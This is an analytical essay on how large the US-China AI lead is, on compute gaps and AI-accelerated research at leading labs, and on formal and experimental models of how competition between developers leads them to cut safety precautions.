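Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Since 2023 every model at the top of this index has been American. On average, the best Chinese model has scored about as well as the best American one did seven months earlier, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The average is consistent with the lead of six to nine months that David Sacks claimed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but the index shows that this prediction was premature.

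Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers:

| Published | What Epoch tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
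| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The later estimates in the table cover narrower skills, so the table doesn't establish that the gap is widening. The measured lag also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide.

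Companies also choose which results to publish. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

All these comparisons cover only released models. If American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release their best models, the true gap is larger than the published one.

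### Why followers keep up

Chinese developers stay close to the leaders with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. At the growth rate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months. If computing power alone determined how good a model was, these companies would be about two years behind. The calculation is rough, because a company can concentrate its chips on a single model, but it suggests that something else helps followers a lot.

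Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses one possible explanation for how followers keep up, which is that scarcity makes them more inventive. DeepSeek has developed several methods that save computing power, but larger labs can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The essay therefore concludes that followers probably do not invent faster than leaders.

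Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other labs produced models similar to OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to reason at length before answering, within months of its release. Published research helps followers, as does knowing that a method works. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, though they move to the leading labs as well as away from them. Leaders can also copy followers.

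Followers can also use the leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, whereas researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with only about 4 billion. The essay's guess is that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

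Copying and distillation help a follower catch up, but not overtake. After a new model appears, a follower still has to work out the method and train its own model, which might take another three months. Distillation also depends on the leader's willingness to sell access. A lab could extend its lead by keeping its best model for its own research or selling it only to selected customers. The short leads of 2025 and 2026 are therefore partly a result of how companies chose to sell access to their models.

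### The gap in computing power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

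Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November, puts the American site's capacity at 1,475,000, so Horinger's 81,000 would be about 5.5% of that.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. A lack of advanced memory currently holds Huawei back, which Chinese factories should ease by 2028. But over the same period, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

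Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is, because Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity at Horinger, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The United States could narrow the gap further by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The American lead in chips therefore depends on US export policy as well as Huawei's engineering.

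China is much closer to the United States in data-centre buildings and electricity than in chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*) count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. Yew and Wen (2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*) describe how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. If China obtained enough good chips, it could probably put them to use quickly.

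### What faster research does to a six-month lead

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another. Progress is easiest to measure in "old months", each being the amount of progress a lab used to make in a month. The table shows what happens after a year under four assumptions.

| During the year | Leader's advantage, in old months of progress | How long ago the leader was where the follower is now |
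|---|---|---|
| Both labs keep the old pace | 6 | 6 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the follower doesn't | 18 | 9 months |
| The follower doubles its pace six months after the leader | 12 | 6 months |
| Both double their pace at the start | 6 | 3 months |

Whether the leader keeps its lead depends less on how fast AI improves than on who gets to use it for research. If the leader starts six months ahead and AI doubles only its research speed, it makes progress in the next year that used to take 24 months. The follower makes 12 months' worth, so the lead grows to 18 months. If both double their speed, which could happen if the leader sells its research tools to everyone, the leader's advantage in capability stays the same, but the follower can cover that distance in three months instead of six.

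The last column corresponds to the lag that Epoch measures, which changes slowly, so a stable lag is weak evidence that nothing has changed. When only the leader speeds up, the lag stays at six months for the first half of the year, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached at the old pace. After that, the lag is (6 + *t*)/2 months, where *t* is the number of months since the leader sped up. By the end of the year, the leader's advantage has tripled, but the measured lag has grown only from six months to nine.

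Some evidence suggests that a leading lab has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

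METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

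This is the best evidence yet for the process that Aschenbrenner describes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of its competitors. The study also covered only one lab, so it can't show whether Anthropic's rivals are speeding up less. The table shows that the length of a lead depends on this difference.

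Epoch's estimates provide a rough check. Open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025, around the time Anthropic's acceleration began. If the leaders had doubled their pace and the followers had not, the lag would have averaged about four months between January and May 2026 and reached 7.5 months by October. Epoch found a lag of four months for January to May, and six to seven months on the cyber test in October. The match may be a coincidence, since the tests differ and an error of a month or two would erase it. Still, the short lags of 2026 don't rule out a lead that is starting to grow.

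Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors could use what it knows, and that it can keep at least some of that knowledge from them.

### A lead in models and a lead in power

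The power a country gains from AI depends on how many copies of its models it can run as well as on how good they are. A 2025 RAND commentary predicted that Chinese models would catch up but argued that the United States still had an advantage because it owned far more chips. If two countries have equally good models and one can run ten times as many copies, that country is stronger. A lead in computing power may therefore matter more to an economy than a few months' lead in model quality.

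Armed forces also have to learn to use what the models produce. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

The same paper gives an example in which science moves too fast for this to be reassuring. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might become detectable. A rival would have to build and deploy the sensors, but it could benefit without reorganising its whole navy.

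The contributors to the 2025 volume from RAND and Perry World House disagree about much, but none argues that reaching AGI first would bring lasting dominance. James Fearon, the most sceptical, doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear state. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Despite its enormous advantages, America has not been able to coerce the Kim regime into giving them up, and an AI-driven boom would not change that. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, nuclear powers could move them to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal.

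Fearon sees some value in being early. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In such cases a defender needs time to adapt, so a lead of months could decide who holds a disputed territory, even if it could not bring global dominance.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at roughly the same time. They add that a leader would not know how large its advantage was or how long it would last, which should discourage it from dramatic action. The first prediction has held up reasonably well. They also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, because companies lead the field and want publicity, but Anthropic's redactions weaken that assumption.

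Miles Brundage thinks being first has benefits, and that developers cut corners because of them. But he expects other states to be close behind, partly because labs are too poorly protected to stop a determined government from stealing their work. Computing power would then be the main limit on what those states could do with the stolen work, so on this view America's advantage in computing power protects its lead better than secrecy does.

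Sarah Kreps wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure for predicting crises, rather than as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. She thinks a long period in which governments are unsure of each other's progress is more dangerous than AGI's arrival, so she favours moving quickly and openly. She concedes that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Her argument shows why a lead might be less useful than an understanding between rivals, but it doesn't show that a state with a lead would share it.

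Karl Mueller points out that China may not want to build advanced AI first. It could let American companies do the expensive work, obtain the results by espionage, and try to use them better than the United States does. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private lab. Letting the United States go first fits Horowitz's theory, but the strategy would fail if Aschenbrenner is right that the leader soon can no longer be caught.

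### What would favour each side

The lag on private tests is the simplest measure to watch. If the leading labs have doubled their pace since October 2025 and the followers have not, a lag that began at three months should reach about 13 or 14 months by October 2027. If it is still six or seven months then, the followers are probably speeding up too, as Horowitz would expect. A single long lag would not prove that the leaders are pulling away, because the lag of Chinese models has already varied between four and 14 months since 2023.

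A leading lab's decision to stop selling its best models would be more informative. If followers still kept pace, that would show that they can make the same discoveries by themselves and that leads are short even without distillation. If they fell steadily behind, that would show that the leader can choose how much of its lead to give away. Outsiders would need access to unreleased models to tell which had happened, and METR's experience suggests that companies may not let them publish what they find.

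How countries use their models is the relevant evidence for whether a lead in AI brings power. On Horowitz's account, a country with slightly worse AI can outperform the leader by adopting it better. That account would be doubtful if a lead of a few months gave one country a capability that its rivals could neither copy nor counter for years. This would most likely happen first in cyberwarfare, where Scharre expects the fastest adoption.

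## When competition leads developers to cut safety: the formal models

A developer whose rivals are close behind can't spend long on safety if it wants to stay in front. The formal models of this pressure grew out of economists' work on patent races. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for research without knowing when it will succeed, and its chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee its lead. None of these models includes a disaster that harms every competitor.

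### Two teams that know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, which can end in disaster. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

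A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds its rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a payoff of 0 for every team means a disaster hurts them all equally, whoever causes it.

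Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap *D* (Armstrong and colleagues write Δ). If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To finish first it needs a safety level just below *s* − *D*, so this is worth almost *s* − *D*.

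Undercutting is worthwhile if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more.

Suppose *D* is 0.3, so the leader would use up its whole advantage by being 0.3 safer than the follower. If *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. The leader can't be any safer than that without being undercut. If it chose 0.8, for example, the follower would get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by accepting defeat and almost 0.5 by undercutting.

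The leader wins in both cases, so competition makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. With *e* = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. These could have been 1 and 0.5 if the follower could promise not to undercut.

The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the leader time for safety. A larger lead lets the leader be safer, but halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. If the two teams felt different degrees of enmity, only the follower's would matter, since the follower decides whether to undercut the leader. An American lead would therefore be safer if China's leaders thought an American victory would be tolerable. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. That deal might persuade them, but in this model it would do more good if offered earlier, provided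 that China believed it.

### How much a small lead decides

If the two teams are tied, *D* is 0 and the formula gives no safety, however mild their enmity. This extreme result follows from the assumption that a team with even the slightest edge is certain to win. A tied team can raise its chance of winning from a half to certainty by being slightly less careful than its rival, and the rival can do the same, until neither takes any precautions.

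Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck plays a part. A state whose score is ahead by *L* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the score makes no difference, and as *m* grows the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

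Their payoffs determine what two equally capable states would do if they knew they were tied. Each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *mx*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut raises its expected payoff by *mxse*/4. But its technology is also less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*), so both states choose this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for bitter rivals, with *e* = 1.

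| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety when tied | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Luck therefore makes a close race safer, but the race can still be dangerous when a lead only modestly improves the odds of winning. When a lead of 0.1 wins only 60% of the time, bitter rivals who are tied still accept a 50% risk.

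Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and more decisive when they are improving an existing technology. By that reasoning, labs scaling up a known method are in a more dangerous race than labs that still need a breakthrough.

The disagreement between Horowitz and Aschenbrenner corresponds more closely to *e* than to *m*. If followers can soon obtain similar AI and use it well, as Horowitz expects, coming second does little harm and *e* is low. If the winner can dominate everyone else, *e* is close to 1. Competitors in these models act on what they believe *e* to be, so persuading leaders that Aschenbrenner is right would make them less careful even if he is wrong.

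### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams don't know any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
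|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand. Such a team is unlikely to change the result by cutting its safety a little, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind it has to respond. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the largest risks, but they seldom win. When μ is high, this makes private knowledge much safer than public knowledge. When capability and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the last row.

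Emery, Park and Trager treated this result as a warning about information, but also noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The result depends on some strong assumptions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, described two of these as extreme: that the highest score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

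Relaxing the first assumption often changes which is more dangerous, private or public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when states learn each other's strength, those far apart compete less, while those close together cut safety drastically. In a very decisive race, the cuts by close rivals matter more, so public knowledge is more dangerous. In less decisive races, the reduced competition between distant rivals matters more. A state that sees a wide gap can then be careful, but one that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps taking risks in case the rival is close.

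The United States raced to build the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show why such uncertainty matters. But their earlier draft also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A project may therefore keep hurrying for other reasons even after it learns that its rival is not a threat.

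Disclosing AI labs' capabilities could reduce the pressure to race between some rivals and increase it between others. If an outside report confirmed that Chinese developers were a year behind, American labs would have less reason to fear them, and the Chinese labs might stop trying to be first. If the same report showed that two American labs were a week apart, each would have more reason to skip tests. Regulators could partly avoid this problem by checking each lab's precautions without publishing its capabilities.

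Relaxing the second assumption makes the race look worse. The losers of an AI race would also own powerful systems that could cause disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, who take the fewest precautions. If everyone's safety depends on every competitor's precautions, each is tempted to rely on the others'.

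### Deploying now or waiting to learn more

In the models described so far, each competitor makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has them choose repeatedly over time. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, passing through three levels of knowledge at a pace that depends partly on luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has reached the second level, it can also choose to deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it can use the technology without danger. Waiting therefore makes a state safer, but its rival may deploy first.

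One consequence is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In an example with low enmity (*e* = 0.3), one state is at the second level of knowledge and the other at the first. What they do depends on the chance that deploying their most powerful version causes a disaster:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy it immediately |
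| About 17–20% | The laggard waits |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up |

Suppose that safety researchers reduce this risk from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is safer, but both states stop waiting. As a result, with the example's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements do reduce the total risk, because both states are already deploying and can't become more reckless.

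Stafford and colleagues think it may sometimes be better to withhold small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, which complicates Rendall and colleagues' suggestion that rivals should share methods for keeping AI under control. They don't recommend secrecy in general, because states that are bitter enough rivals to deploy dangerous technology anyway will be safer if they know how to reduce the danger. The argument for withholding applies mainly to rivals who are still holding back from deployment, and only if fear of an accident is what restrains them.

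Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a wider gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, a wider gap always allows the leader to be safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the effect of the gap depends on the laggard. A laggard that is far behind or doesn't much mind losing will usually accept defeat. But one that fears defeat and has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows may deploy a version it barely understands. Catching up would reduce that risk, because the laggard could then reach the same capability more safely.

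Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then also take more risk, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports related behaviour among human players, who risked only their own rewards. Stafford and colleagues found that their conclusions also hold in a version of their model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

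If these conditions describe the United States and China, American policy could make China more dangerous by leaving it behind but still close enough to compete. Helping China catch up or extending the American lead until China gave up might then reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both policies and prefer to reduce enmity, because lower enmity never increases the risk in their model.

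The benefit of waiting depends on whether states learn about safety while they wait. In the model, they advance at a fixed rate whether or not they deploy. Dafoe has elsewhere raised the possibility that researchers can do much of AI safety work only once a powerful system exists. If so, states would learn less by waiting before that point than the model assumes, and the most useful pause would come between building a system and deploying it.

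### Dividing an industry among more firms

In the table of average risks above, the risk is higher with five teams than with two in every column. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case the careless teams are the weak ones, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

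In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed industry total, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Because the total is fixed, this effect comes from more competition rather than more resources.

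They also found that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they would expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that racing can be rational in this case because a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe.

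Suppose three equally matched firms race to build AGI for a prize worth 30, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 0.8 × 30/3 = 8 on average. It also expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 from the catastrophe, so racing is worth −12. If one firm dropping out would lower the risk only to 18%, that firm would still expect to lose 18 and would have no chance of the prize, so it prefers to race. All three would be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0.

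Making the catastrophe worse has little effect on this choice. If dropping out didn't lower the risk, the firm would face the same expected loss either way, and racing would be better by 8 however bad the catastrophe was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion about the timing of deployment, where a loss that everyone shares cancels out of each competitor's decision. In the example, one firm's withdrawal lowers the risk by two percentage points, so the size of the catastrophe matters a little, and the firm would drop out if the loss were above 400.

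A firm should therefore be deterred only by the danger it adds, which can be much smaller than the total danger. This limits what warnings can achieve. An executive can be convinced that AI might end humanity and still race, if they believe that others would build it anyway with nearly the same risk. But this reasoning depends heavily on the premise that one firm hardly affects the risk, which is more plausible for the fifth-best lab than for the leading one, whose advances the others copy and whose pace they try to match.

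Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra money on precautions, but more dangerous when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Mergers can help, and so can a cautious government project that leads private firms to slow down too. Firms may also sincerely want rules that bind all of them, since such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why the heads of leading labs kept racing in September 2026 while asking for strict limits.

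Mergers would have drawbacks that these results don't cover. Katzke and Futerman worry about concentrated power at home, and that risk grows if a single company controls the most capable AI. A merger of American labs would also leave their Chinese competitors in the race, and no regulator has authority over both. Having fewer American firms might therefore slow the race less than the theory suggests.

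### When competition makes firms more careful

Competition can also reward safety if the firm that takes precautions benefits from them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products with it. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and it may be fined. The agencies can reduce such accidents by training the model further on their own data or by paying the provider to do more safety training.

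The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency next decides how much safety training to add and how many customers to serve. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from the others. If the agencies acted as one company, they would ignore this benefit, because moving customers from one agency to another earns the group nothing. Competing agencies therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

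We can estimate the difference using Tsoy's formulas. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data. If the provider does little safety training itself, each agency's level of safety is about 53% higher than the level that would maximise the group's profit.

Adding competitors can also reduce safety. With the other assumptions unchanged, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety by about 17%. The agencies compete harder over safety, but each serves fewer customers and so has less to gain from preventing accidents.

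The provider may spend too little on safety training. The training helps every agency at once, so its benefit grows with the number of customers, and a provider with enough of them may do all the safety work itself. But the provider has to bargain over its fees, so it receives only part of what the training is worth. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but each negotiates alone, and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors will share. A minimum safety standard can correct this underspending, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

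Frontier labs are in the provider's position, so the most encouraging result applies to their customers, not to them. Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, so it leaves out the race between labs, and it covers everyday accidents but not catastrophes. The mechanism is still relevant to the labs. A lab that sells to banks and hospitals has customers who will pay for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes, much as Dafoe expects companies to want AI that follows instructions.

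Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they want a rival to take the risk of trying the technology first. They expect premature deployment to be more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Labs that train similar models by similar methods meet this condition.

### Two assumptions about the price of safety

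All the models in which competition makes AI more dangerous share the assumption that safety costs speed or performance. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability at a rate of one for one. Suppose instead that each unit of safety costs *t* units of capability. The same reasoning as before then gives a safety level of *D*/(*te*), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the results are:

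| Cost of safety *t* | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Reducing the burden of safety work can therefore remove the danger completely, even between bitter rivals. Dafoe's optimistic, middling and pessimistic views of how hard safety is correspond to different values of *t*. The burden probably isn't zero, because tests take time and safety research uses the same chips as capabilities research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this trade-off over chips in a model of how fast competing labs advance. But some safety work also makes models more useful, and for that work *t* may be negative.

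Safety slows a lab less if customers will pay for it, because the lab can spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers, which lowers *t*. If customers value safety enough, the most careful lab will also be the fastest, and no rival will gain by being less careful. Tsoy's agencies lose money when their chatbots make mistakes, so they compete to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues' teams compete by taking more risks, because precautions earn them nothing until after they have won.

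Customers will only pay for safety that benefits them and that they can recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, observes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread widely, appear late or are hard to trace. Some of these harms fall on people who never bought the product, such as victims of AI-generated sexual images made without their consent. The report also warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

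In the extreme case, a loss of control over a very capable AI, nearly all of the damage would fall on people other than the lab's customers. Customers also can't tell from using a model whether its successor will stay under control. They therefore have little reason to pay for the work that would prevent such a loss, the kind of safety work Dafoe considers most at risk from competition. A regulator could make labs pay for the risks they impose on others, or require the same precautions from all of them. In the two-team race, a rule that stopped the follower from undercutting the leader on safety would let the leader choose complete safety and still win.

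## How people and companies behave under competitive pressure

Formal models of a race usually assume that competitors calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simplified AI race for money to see how they would behave. Their study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, appeared in July 2026, and a follow-up in August had language models play the same game. Evidence about real developers comes mostly from their published safety policies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both include provisions about competitors' behaviour.

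### A race for a two-pound prize

The participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds and nobody knew which would be the last.

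In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both moved safely and 2 units each if both moved unsafely. If they chose differently, the one who moved unsafely earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe a third of the time faced a 20% risk.

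These rules make it very tempting to cheat a little. The table shows what a player would earn on average in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player makes one Unsafe move, the rival none | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds little risk even in the most dangerous version of the game. But when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always play Unsafe do much worse than two who always play Safe. At 10%, the Unsafe pair does slightly better, so that version hardly poses a dilemma.

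### What the players did

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

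The researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results did not match their model. In that version, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% version is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but these players joined later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the earlier version. The level of risk has no significant effect in the regressions, which control for nationality and leave out the first round.

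The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance, so they are more likely to reflect chance. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to move unsafely when their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

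People were also much less sensitive to danger than theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. With its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Its predictions come close to the real players' choices only if the model includes a lot of random behaviour.

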